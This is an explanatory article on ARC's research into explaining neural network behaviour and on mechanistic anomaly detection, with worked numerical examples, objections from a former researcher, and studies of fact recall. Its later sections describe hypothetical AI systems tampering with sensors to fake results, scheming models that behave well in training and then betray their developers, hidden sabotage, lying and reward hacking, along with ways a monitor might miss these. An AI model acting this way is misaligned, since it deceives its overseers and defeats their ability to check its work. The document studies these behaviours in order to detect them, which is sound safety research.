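| uv | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| f | 6 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The whole deviation at (0, 3) comes from v, which explains only one sixth of the variance. Wording was likewise fully responsible for some "yes" outputs, although its average share was 3.4%. But wording is a rare mechanism, whereas v contributes on almost every input. This instance is unusual only because v is three standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in 740 inputs.

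The terms themselves are more informative than their percentage shares of the total. At (−1, 2), the terms are −2, 2 and −2, and f is −2, so the shares are 100%, −100% and 100%. These sum to 100% but can't be treated as probabilities, and 2u and uv each appear to account for the whole output. At (1, −1), the terms cancel, so calculating shares would require dividing by zero, even though all three mechanisms are active.

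A mechanism's average share is now the average of its responsibilities weighted by each instance's squared deviation, so large deviations count the most. With disjoint mechanisms, it was the plain average. We need the weights because (T_k/f) × f² = T_k × f, whose average is the covariance in the formula above. For 2u, the weighted average is 4/6.

If u and v have a correlation of 0.5, the product uv averages 0.5, and so does f. The variance of f rises to 8.25, of which 4 comes from 2u, 1 from v and 1.25 from uv. The remaining 2 comes from the covariance between 2u and v and belongs to u and v jointly. The covariance formula splits it equally, for totals of 5 for 2u, 2 for v and 1.25 for uv.

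We could defend a different split if we knew that v partly results from u, say v = 0.5u + 0.87w with w independent of u. If we write f in terms of u and w, the terms in u alone explain 6.75 of the variance, the term in w alone explains 0.75 and the term in their product explains 0.75. The function and the distribution of its inputs have not changed, so they do not determine the shares. The bottle example had the same problem, and the remedy there was also more detail about how the causes are connected. The deviation at (0, 3) also changes, to 2.5, with 3 from v and −0.5 from uv, because uv is 0 at that point and 0.5 on average.

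### The presumption of independence

We could read the three terms off the formula for f, but a network's formula has far too many terms for that. The usual way to learn about a network's average behaviour is to run it on a random sample of inputs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, object that this does not show why the average is what it is. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, something in its structure must be responsible. Sampling does not show what that is, and it would work just as well if the circuit were scrambled until nobody could follow it.

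Proofs do use a network's structure, but they quickly become impractical. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between every pair of parts, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Shorter proofs give looser bounds. ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, a mathematical argument that assumes quantities are unrelated until someone points out a relation. For a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers, ARC's heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the lower bounds from proofs.

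The default assumption is called the presumption of independence:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y], unless we know of a connection between X and Y.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the presumption of independence with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, the probability of both is 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Other facts change this estimate. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and thus twice as likely to be prime. All known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same method would also predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1 if we didn't notice that one of x and x + 1 is always even.

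The method can also give wrong answers for small circuits. In one of the paper's examples, a circuit with three random input bits ends in a gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Treating every gate as independent gives an output of 1 with probability 30/64, but the true probability is 16/64 because the two earlier gates share an input. A heuristic explanation can point out connections like this one.

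The paper defines a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. It should obey the ordinary rules of averages and never contradict a proof it has been given. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that it should not be able to predict its own errors. More arguments do not always bring the guess closer to the truth. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and we know nothing else about them, so our guess for their sum is 0. If we then get a proof that A is 1, we should raise the guess to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1 and the old guess was closer.

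### Covariance propagation, layer by layer

Christiano and colleagues' best-developed method starts from the distribution of a network's inputs and estimates means and covariances layer by layer. The simplest networks to try this on are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between linear layers that compute weighted sums of their inputs and activation functions that change each sum separately. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone.

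Let u and v again be independent standard normals, and let a linear layer compute

a = u and b = 0.6u + 0.8v.

This step is exact. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, so a and b both have mean 0. To get the covariance, we multiply each pair of weights by the covariance of their inputs and add the results. The variance of b is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the covariance of a and b is 1 × 0.6 × Var(u) = 0.6, which comes entirely from u.

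ReLU then turns a and b into h_1 and h_2. Each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, because half of a standard normal's values become 0. For the covariance we can use a formula that Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take from earlier work on covariance propagation:

Cov(h_1, h_2) = Σ_k (1/k!) × c_k × c_k × Cov(a, b)^k.

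Here k = 1, 2, 3, …, and c_k is a Hermite coefficient, which measures how strongly the activation function responds to the degree-k part of its input. The average slope is c_1, and the average curvature is c_2. For ReLU, c_1 is 0.5, because the slope is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and c_2 is 0.399. The first term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.150, the second is 0.029, and the rest add 0.001 in total, for a covariance of 0.180. If a and b had different means or variances, each would have its own coefficients.

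Let the network's output be g = h_1 + h_2. Its mean is 0.798, and its variance is

0.341 + 0.341 + 0.300 + 0.057 + 0.002 = 1.041.

The first two numbers are the variances of h_1 and h_2, and the others are twice the terms of their covariance. If we had assumed h_1 and h_2 were independent, we would have estimated 0.682.

These numbers can serve as the p_k did in the disjoint case. They add up to the quantity we want to explain, and we can trace each one back through the network. For example, the 0.300 starts as the variance of u, becomes a covariance between a and b in the linear layer, and passes through the average slope of ReLU. In ARC's post, an explanation can include or leave out links of this kind, from the variance of one quantity to the covariance of two others.

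The calculation is exact up to this point because a and b are normal. The outputs h_1 and h_2 are not normal, since each is 0 half the time, but covariance propagation still treats the sums entering the next activation function as jointly normal. Christiano and colleagues justify this by noting that the normal distribution has the highest entropy for the known means and covariances, so it assumes the least beyond them. In a wide layer, a sum over many neurons is often close to normal, but small errors can build up from layer to layer.

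### What cumulants add

Cumulant propagation also tracks relations among three or more quantities. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second cumulant of two variables is their covariance. A third cumulant measures the relation among three variables that remains after accounting for their means and covariances. For variables with mean 0, it is the average of their product. In a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third on are 0, so covariance propagation amounts to setting them to 0.

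The function f = 2u + v + uv shows what covariance propagation can miss. When u and v are independent, u, v and uv have no covariance with one another, although u and v completely determine uv. Their third cumulant is E[u × v × uv] = E[u²] × E[v²] = 1. Ignoring it still gives the correct variance of f, which is 6. But if a later part of the network cubes f, covariance propagation estimates the average of f³ as 0, while the true average is 12, all of it from the three-way relation among 2u, v and uv.

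A layer with n neurons has about n² covariances and n³ third cumulants, so tracking them all soon takes a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues track only the cumulants listed in the argument and set the rest to 0. In this version, a heuristic explanation is a list of relations inside the network, and each addition to the list can change the estimate.

Leaving items off the list can produce impossible results. In one of the paper's examples, X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. The covariance of X and Z hasn't been computed, so the method sets it to 0. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. When higher cumulants are missing, Christiano and colleagues know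 of no such repair that avoids an exponential amount of computation. The comparison with the p_k is therefore limited, because any selection of disjoint mechanisms has a total probability between 0 and P, while a selection of covariance terms can have a negative sum.

### How complete is an explanation?

We also need some way to tell whether a list of relations explains enough. ARC's answer is surprise accounting, which measures explanations in bits. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a particular side. The formula is

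total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first part counts how many details of the explanation had to turn out a certain way for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without any explanation, we would expect each output to be TRUE half the time, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Then we notice three things:

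- The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. This costs 1 bit and leaves 106.25, for a total of 107.25.
- The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a regular pattern, which makes the two inputs to the last gate slightly less likely to agree. This costs 15 more bits and leaves 91.17, for a total of 107.17.
- Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This costs another 7 bits, but now the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half, so the output must be TRUE. Nothing remains unexplained, and the total is 23 bits.

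ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying it in negated form, so there is no reason to expect an explanation with a much lower total. Listing all 256 cases would also leave nothing unexplained, but it would take 256 steps that each happen to work out. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues had already called an exhaustive proof a valid but bad explanation.

Surprise accounting could also help decide which mechanisms to list. Splitting one mechanism into two variants adds detail to the explanation, which increases the total surprise, so the split is worthwhile only if it reduces the surprise of the model's behaviour by more. If a network has simply memorised a set of facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation available. But surprise accounting scores an explanation as a whole and does not divide the credit among its parts. In the example, the pattern of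 NOT gates lowered the total by only 0.08 bits when ARC added it, yet the last step would not have worked without it. Its credit depends on the order in which we add the steps, a problem that the Shapley value solves by averaging over all orders.

### Estimates that have to match sampling

Surprise accounting requires a good estimator, and for years ARC had no clear test of whether an estimator was good enough. In 2025 it adopted random sampling as the standard to beat. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every network architecture has an estimator with three properties. Given the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs, the estimator's squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling would achieve. It may use an explanation of the network that is not much longer than the list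 of the network's weights. It must also be mechanistic, a term ARC does not define formally.

Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never extrapolates from the inputs it has checked to those it has not. Suppose its initial estimate of the average output is 0, and it then checks a hundred of the 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 each time. It should raise its estimate to 100/2^n, whereas a sampling method would estimate 1. The mechanistic estimate can reach 1 only if the explanation includes a reason why the other inputs also give 1. To rule out explanations that simply contain the answer, ARC also requires accurate estimates for a question chosen at random from many about the same network.

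Structural knowledge can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. In ARC's example, a detector raises an alarm only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know that the conditions are independent, we can estimate the probability of an alarm as 10^−18 after about three million samples, instead of the roughly 10^18 we would otherwise need.

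The most progress so far has been on MLPs with random weights. Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of such a network over normally distributed inputs by propagating cumulants up to a chosen order K. The covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n in a network with n neurons per layer, so the later terms of the formula above hardly matter when the network is wide. Wu and colleagues had to treat a neuron's covariance with itself separately, because it does not shrink with width and cutting the formula short there leaves an error that widening the network does not remove.

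With that corrected, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, their fastest version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it fell behind sampling once K reached 4. It also estimated rare-event probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695 to within 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With the same computation, sampling does worse on such events than always guessing zero.

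Random weights are the easy case, because training creates structure that the estimator does not account for. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that their guarantees, which hold only for random networks, may no longer have applied once training had begun. ARC has also studied two-layer networks with a trained second layer. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work on them, because the method keeps low-order cumulants, which may not be the largest. ARC plans to follow the training process and record structure as it forms. In its 2026 overview, it describes its thinking on this step as half-baked and says its researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial example.

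### From the average to a single instance

A perfect estimate of an average does not identify which mechanism was responsible for one output. The average of 2u + v + uv is 0, so an estimator that always returned 0 would be exactly right about the average but give no information about (0, 3) or (−1, 2). The variance and its three terms are more informative, but those terms are averages of squares. At (−1, 2), the squared output is 4. The squares of 2u, v and uv add up to 12, and the products between different terms contribute the other −8. These products average 0 over all inputs, so an explanation of the variance can ignore them, but on this instance their total is twice as large in magnitude as the squared output.

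The terms from covariance propagation are also hard to interpret on a single input. In 2u + v + uv, each variance term belongs to a visible part of the function, which has a definite value on each input. The 0.300 in the ReLU network belongs to the linear part of each neuron's response. We can calculate that part's value on one input, but the result is odd. When a = −1, the neuron h_1 is off and outputs 0. Splitting this output into the parts we used for the covariance gives 0.399 from the constant part, −0.5 from the linear part, 0 from the quadratic part and 0.101 from everything else. The zero output appears as several contributions that cancel because the split fits the neuron's behaviour across the whole distribution, while on any one input the neuron is either on or off.

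Under its current research plan, ARC is working on estimating averages first. According to the 2026 overview, nobody has yet turned the idea of detecting outputs that arise for the wrong reasons into a "mathematically well-defined conjecture", and work on it is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models do well on average.

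## How could such a division reveal a prediction made for an unusual reason?

Christiano worked out the disjoint case with a practical problem in mind. In his example of the diamond in the vault, the owner uses the model's predictions of the camera images to choose between plans for protecting it. Under some plans the diamond stays in the vault, while under others someone tampers with the cameras so that it only appears to stay. The model predicts the same images in both cases, so the owner can't use them to tell the plans apart.

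ARC calls its proposed solution mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea Mark Xu developed with Christiano. Introducing an interview with Xu, Filan (2023) described the aim as detecting bad behaviour without having to know exactly what it looks like. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data, whereas ARC's method would look for inputs that the model processes differently. These need not be the same inputs, because a model can process an ordinary input in an unusual way or a strange input in the usual way.

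### The normal reason

The owner starts with a training set of situations in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was there. If the model works like a simulation of physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected by a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, they no longer capture light from the diamond. Christiano argues in ARC's 2022 post that even a replica correct to the last atom would not fit the explanation. The atoms normally stay put because small disturbances can't move them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged.

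Christiano even suggests that if the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason after the robber has acted, we could define the robber's action as not stealing it. This may look like winning the argument by definition, but he adds that the semantics don't matter in the end, since the real concern is situations in which people appear to be safe. The claim that any realistic way of faking the picture uses a different mechanism from the one behind the training data could, however, turn out to be false.

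### The rule for disjoint mechanisms

A messy model may have thousands of mechanisms for predicting a diamond, and the owner doesn't know which are bad. But if the training set is clean enough, the owner may be confident that the bad mechanisms together account for at most a small share ε of the regularity. Tampering counts as one of these mechanisms even if no training example contains it, because it may still have some probability under the distribution the examples came from.

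Christiano's rule then considers every set of mechanisms that could be the complete set of good ones. A set S is plausibly good if

sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N).

To score a new input, we compute the fraction of the prediction that each plausibly good set explains and take the lowest. If any plausibly good set explains none of the prediction, the owner assumes the worst and rejects the plan.

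As long as ε is an upper bound, the set of all the good mechanisms is plausibly good. When a bad mechanism produces the prediction, that set accounts for none of it and the score is 0, so the rule catches every bad instance. The rule can also raise false alarms, because a harmless mechanism can be missing from a plausibly good set too.

The question-answering model from the first section had three mechanisms for "yes": reading (0.60), recall (0.25) and wording (0.03), with a total of 0.88.

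| ε | Probability a set must reach | Plausibly good sets | Mechanisms that score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.862 | all three | none |
| 5% | 0.836 | all three; reading and recall | wording |
| 30% | 0.616 | all three; reading and recall; reading and wording | wording, recall |

Suppose that wording is the only bad mechanism. At 5% the rule flags the 34 "yes" outputs in a thousand that come from wording alone. At 2% it misses them all, because reading and recall reach only 0.85 and the rule has to count wording among the good mechanisms. At 30% it also flags the 284 outputs from recall. For disjoint mechanisms, an instance scores 0 exactly when its mechanism's average share is at most ε. The largest set that fails to explain the instance leaves out only that mechanism, so if that set falls short, every other set that fails to explain it does too.

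The bound has to apply to the share of the regularity, not the share of all inputs. An owner who knows that wording occurs on 3% of inputs and sets ε to 3% will miss it, because it accounts for 3.4% of the "yes" outputs. In the vault, the two shares are almost the same if the diamond appears on camera in nearly every training example.

Small values of ε also take many checks to justify. If the owner checks about 60 randomly chosen training instances and finds nothing wrong with them, this supports a bound of 5% with 95% confidence. A bound of one in a billion would take about three billion checks, each thorough enough to detect tampering.

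The scores are 0 or 1 only if we can see which mechanism was at work. If we know only that the question was leading, the responsibilities are 0.32, 0.53 and 0.14. At ε = 5%, the set without wording explains 86% of the prediction in expectation, so the input scores 0.86. The owner would need another threshold to decide whether that is good enough.

### Sub-explanations

Christiano proposes the same procedure for explanations in general, because real explanations are not lists of disjoint events. A sub-explanation keeps some of an explanation's mechanisms and ignores the rest. It is plausibly good if it still explains 1 − ε of the behaviour on the clean training set. A new input's score is the smallest amount of the behaviour on that input that any plausibly good sub-explanation explains. For a network explained by covariance propagation, the mechanisms to keep or drop would be links between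 variances and covariances.

The function f = 2u + v + uv shows how this differs from the disjoint case. The term 2u accounts for 4 of the 6 units of variance, and v and uv for 1 each. At ε = 20%, a sub-explanation must account for at least 4.8 units, so it can drop v or uv but not both, and it must always keep 2u. The input (1, 0) scores 1 because its whole output comes from 2u. The input (0, 3) scores 0 because its whole output comes from v, so the rule flags it even though v contributes to the output on almost every input.

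Cancelling terms cause a further problem. At (−1, 3), the terms are −2, 3 and −3, and f is −2. Without uv, the remaining terms sum to +1, so they explain −50% of the output. Christiano acknowledges that the approach has many subtleties. One is how to treat a negative score, a question that never arises with disjoint mechanisms.

### Which sets to allow

The rule depends on which parts of an explanation we may leave out. Christiano says that choosing a sub-explanation has to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can arbitrarily label individual cases good or bad.

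Suppose that we could choose freely in the "yes" example, with ε at 5%. For any new input we could find some narrow group it belongs to, such as questions of exactly fourteen words about a river, and define a set that contains every "yes" output except those. The set would explain well over 95% of the regularity and none of the new instance. Every input would therefore score 0, however ordinary it was. (Christiano's post describes the danger as always being able to find a plausibly good reason that does explain the instance. That looks like a slip, since the rule takes the minimum.)

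A long enough list of mechanisms has the same effect even without free choice. In Christiano's example, ε is one in a billion and the diamond's stability on camera has a billion equally important causes, each a different type of object permanence. If a new plan works because of type 79,927,168, a set of mechanisms without that type still explains all but a billionth of the regularity and is plausibly good. The rule can't distinguish this type, or any other, from tampering, so it flags everything. Splitting reading into twenty variants of 0.03 each would cause much the same problem for the question-answering model at ε = 5%. The rule would flag every "yes" that came from reading or wording, and only those from recall would still score 1.

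Christiano considers such false alarms mild and manageable. One remedy is a smaller ε, though this requires a cleaner training set. The other is to have the AI propose a distribution of plans whose reasons for success vary about as much as those in the training data. A set of mechanisms that leaves out type 79,927,168 then fails on only about a billionth of the plans. But if all the plans relied on tampering, a set without tampering would fail on all of them.

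### When a good plan is also unusual

Christiano regards a different kind of false alarm as much more serious. In a slightly richer version of the vault, the diamond can appear safe in three ways:

- Nobody tries to steal it.
- Someone tries to steal it, and a clever defence stops them.
- Someone steals it and tampers with the sensors.

Suppose the training data contain almost no robberies, so that the first way accounts for 99.8% of the regularity, and the clever defence and tampering for 0.1% each. With ε at 0.5%, the rule flags both tampering and the clever defence. No other value of ε separates them, because the rule depends only on how common a mechanism was in training. So an AI that invents a new way of stopping robbers would look as suspicious as one that fakes the pictures.

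Christiano gives three reasons for continuing anyway. An AI confined to the normal mechanism could still find plans that no human would understand, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. For some other uses of the method, it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and have people review them. Most importantly, he sees a possible repair.

### Two sensors

Christiano thinks the problem has no solution when there is only one sensor. "The normal reason the camera shows a diamond" could refer to the diamond being safe, to nobody trying to steal it, or to any other point on the causal path that ends at the camera.

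Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. Both "nobody steals it" and "the defence works" lead to "the diamond is safe", which leads to a normal picture and a normal plate reading. Tampering bypasses the diamond and acts on the camera and the plate separately. If we trace the two readings back when there is no tampering, their causes first meet at "the diamond is safe", which is the event the owner cares about.

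Finding a common cause of both sensor readings is not enough, because a robber who tampers with both sensors is also a common cause. The repaired rule relies on the training data, where nearly all the agreement between the sensors is due to the diamond. The regularity to explain is now that both sensors look normal at once. As before, a sub-explanation must explain 1 − ε of this regularity on the training set, and it must also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, we take the one that explains the least of the agreement between the sensors.

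A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. Let s = n + d measure how safe the diamond is, where n reflects whether anyone tries to steal it and d is the effect of a defence. Both sensors read s + t, where t is the effect of tampering. The variables n, d and t are independent with mean 0, and their variances on the training set are 1, 0.01 and 0.01. The covariance of the two readings is therefore 1.02. With ε at 2%, a sub-explanation has to account for at least 98% of that covariance, which is 0.9996.

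If we treat n, d and t as three terms of a sum, we can drop d and t and still have 1.00. A new input where only t is large and one where only d is large both score 0, which is the problem the repair should solve. Under the repaired rule:

- **Tampering (t = 3, the rest 0).** We keep the links from t to each sensor, so both readings have an explanation. We drop the link from the variance of t to the covariance of the sensors, which costs only 0.01. What remains explains each reading but not why they agree, so the score is 0.
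- **Defence (d = 3, the rest 0).** We have to keep the link from d to s, because nothing else explains the readings. We also have to keep the link from the variance of s to the covariance of the sensors, which accounts for 1.01 of the 1.02. Together these two links explain the agreement, so the score is 1.

The result depends on treating the effect of s on the covariance as a single link. If the explanation had separate links from the variances of n and d to the covariance, we could drop the one from d with a loss of 0.01, and the rule would flag the defence again. Christiano says the approach's success depends on the details of how explanations and attributions work. In 2022 he found it plausible for the kind of explanation that cumulant propagation gives, but he had mostly set it aside until those details were clear.

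He also suggests a toy version based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Two sensors each monitor one cell. In every training example where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a glider (a small pattern that moves diagonally) has travelled from one sensor to the other. On a new input, a separate glider hits each sensor, and the 200-step interval is a coincidence.

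### Objections from inside ARC

David Matolcsi was a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans. He explained why in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One of them, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), discusses this proposal.

Matolcsi expects constant false alarms on unfamiliar events. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training, to snatch the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would classify this as normal while still excluding tampering. His colleagues agreed that nanobots would probably trigger an alarm, but they expected only fairly outlandish events to do so. Matolcsi thought a robber with a slightly different drilling machine might be enough.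 He also doubts that the disagreement is meaningful, because nobody has an algorithm to test it on.

One ARC researcher, replying to the series, listed false positives among the objections they found most serious. The two-sensor repair could in principle avoid a false positive in the nanobot case, since the diamond is still there and makes both sensors look normal. But this works only if the explanation treats "the diamond is safe" as one event with many possible causes, and the model may not represent it that way.

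To avoid arguing about what counts as an anomaly, ARC often assumed a simpler setting that it calls safe distillation. A slow model that people trust and a fast model that they don't trust have learned the same task. An anomaly is then any case where their answers would differ, and the aim is to detect it without running the slow model. Matolcsi grants that this makes the question precise but doubts that the question becomes easier to answer. For example, if the slow model plays chess by searching every possible continuation and the fast one is a neural network, the two will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine explaining this by matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

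Another of his objections concerns the role of deletion in the repair. ARC's later version, as he describes it, uses the fragility of sensor tampering. If we delete half of the actions in an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with one another. If we delete half of the actions in a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but sees little connection to heuristic explanations, and he raises several difficulties:

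- An AI could hire people to tamper, or build another AI to do it. Deleting part of the plan would then leave either the whole tampering or none of it, and the cameras would never disagree.
- An honest AI might defend the cameras against a robber who is trying to tamper with them. If we delete half of its actions, the robber reaches half of the cameras, and the honest plan looks like tampering.
- Trying every subset of actions takes exponential time, although Matolcsi expects that an efficient search would get around this.

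Deleting parts of the explanation instead of physical actions might deal with the hired people, because the explanation would contain a separate item for each camera they tamper with. Matolcsi says he never understood how this would work. For example, the explanation for any successful defence includes the fact that gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted pictures would become incoherent if that part were deleted.

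Christiano's 2022 rule does answer the gravity case. Under this rule, a sub-explanation must still explain nearly all of the training behaviour, and almost none of that behaviour would survive without constant gravity, so we cannot drop it. Matolcsi says that he may have misunderstood the proposal and that a version based on explanations might make sense. The robber who attacks the cameras is a harder case, and Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged it as a weak spot and had no solution.

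Christiano also hoped the method would catch schemers, which are models that behave well in training only because doing so serves a hidden goal, and that turn on their developers once in use. Matolcsi doubts this too, arguing that a schemer may betray its developers for its usual reason, since it has always done whatever helps it gain power in the long run. A narrower definition of the usual reason would catch the schemer but bring back the false alarms. The schemer may also have committed small, invisible acts of sabotage throughout training, in which case betrayal would not be new.

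In the 2022 post, Christiano replies to the first point by imagining a model that predicts videos but really wants to maximise the number of paperclips. During training it concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive, and later it gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. His method explains why the outputs vary, not why the model does anything at all. In training, the outputs vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary. Its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, so that decision has a covariance of 0 with the output and gets no share of the variance. Once the model starts to lie, its motive is the same, but the variation comes from its strategy, which played no part in the explanation of the training data.

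This reply assumes that the model was honest throughout training, but Matolcsi's point about small acts of sabotage challenges that assumption. The rule tolerates sabotage only if its share stays below ε. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to build a training set that is both diverse enough to be useful and free of misbehaviour. Raising ε to allow for the sabotage would cause more false alarms.

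ARC has changed its view of what an explanation may take for granted. In 2025 it still expected to accept some logical facts without explaining them, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. That was worrying because "the model tells the truth" might be accepted in the same way, and an explanation that assumed honesty could not detect dishonesty for the right reason. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's series, a researcher who had just returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, wrote that ARC no longer holds this view. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to take for granted only facts about the input data, the simpler the better. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple enough to qualify, but the claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself.

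The comment also concedes that if the vault's guardian builds a new AI and hands it the job, neither the guardian nor its owner can be sure that the new AI is trustworthy, and that ARC's methods offer no guarantee about it.

### Where the proposal stands in 2026

ARC used to be more optimistic about its timetable. Its early plan had three steps: define what an explanation is, find explanations for important behaviours, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour occurred because of a given explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months.

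When Christiano became ARC's executive director again in 2026, he still saw finding explanations as the riskiest part of the plan. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he put the chance that finding explanations is tractable below 50%, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant at about 10%. He still believes that explanations will help developers train models according to the causes of what they observe, and not just the observations. But he writes that ARC has not spent much time on training on causes recently, because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

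In the discussion below the post, Christiano described what ARC's estimates might achieve without any test for unusual reasons. Developers would never get the statement that a model is trying to take over. But if they asked for the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, it should jump once the model began to try, unless the investigators wouldn't notice the takeover. Christiano admits that ARC will at some point have to work out how to refer to the causes of patterns in our observations, which is the same problem as with the diamond and the cameras.

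*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's 2026 overview, gives Mike Winer's own views and not the organisation's. He thinks that mechanistic anomaly detection, if it worked, would solve both deceptive alignment (the schemer's kind of good behaviour) and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by means its developers did not intend. He writes that the idea sounds sensible in English, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He "can't even begin to articulate" how the method would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the idea is mostly on hold.

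## What happens when a language model has several ways to reach the same answer?

The three routes to "yes" in the first section (reading, recall and wording) were invented, and were assumed never to be active on the same input. Studies of real language models have found several mechanisms behind one kind of output in fact completion, arithmetic and other tasks, but these mechanisms are usually active on the same input, and their effects on the logits add up or oppose each other. Most of these studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used open models that are small by current standards.

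Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and an MLP. The attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much it copies from that token. The MLP then processes each token position separately.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored her birthplace, or it may be responding to her Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier research had treated every correct completion as recall. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), for example, used 1,209 correct completions to work out where GPT-2 XL stores facts. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these probably relied on heuristics and 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

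They built new datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B using three tests:

- **Is the model completing a fact?** The predicted word must be of the right type, such as a place name after "was born in".
- **Is it confident?** The same prediction must be among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt.
- **Could it be using a heuristic?** Filters look for superficial cues. The subject's name may overlap with the answer or suggest a nationality, or the phrasing may favour one answer whoever the subject is, as when a model completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London". Wikipedia page views indicate whether the subject is famous enough for the model to have memorised the fact.

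Saynova and colleagues then applied causal tracing, the method behind Meng's conclusion. The researcher runs the model on a prompt and records its activations, then corrupts the representation of the subject, which lowers the probability of the answer. Restoring the recorded activations at one token position and layer at a time shows where the lost probability comes back:

restored share = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_normal − p_corrupted).

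| Scenario | How Saynova and colleagues collected examples | Examples for GPT-2 XL | Where restoring activations matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences that do not continue with a name or number | 1,000 | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
| Guesswork | Answers of the right type that fail the confidence test | 3,282 | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
| Heuristic recall | Confident answers about invented people, with one kind of cue | 8,352 | No decisive position |
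| Exact recall | Confident, correct answers about well-known subjects, with no detected cue | 1,322 | Middle-layer MLPs, last token of the subject |

Meng and colleagues interpreted the peak they found in the middle-layer MLPs as a sign that these layers recall facts. Only the exact-recall examples clearly support that conclusion when tested alone.

### What an average hides

Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixed sample of 330 exact-recall, 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork examples. The average again showed the peak in the middle layers, although 67% of the examples did not support it.

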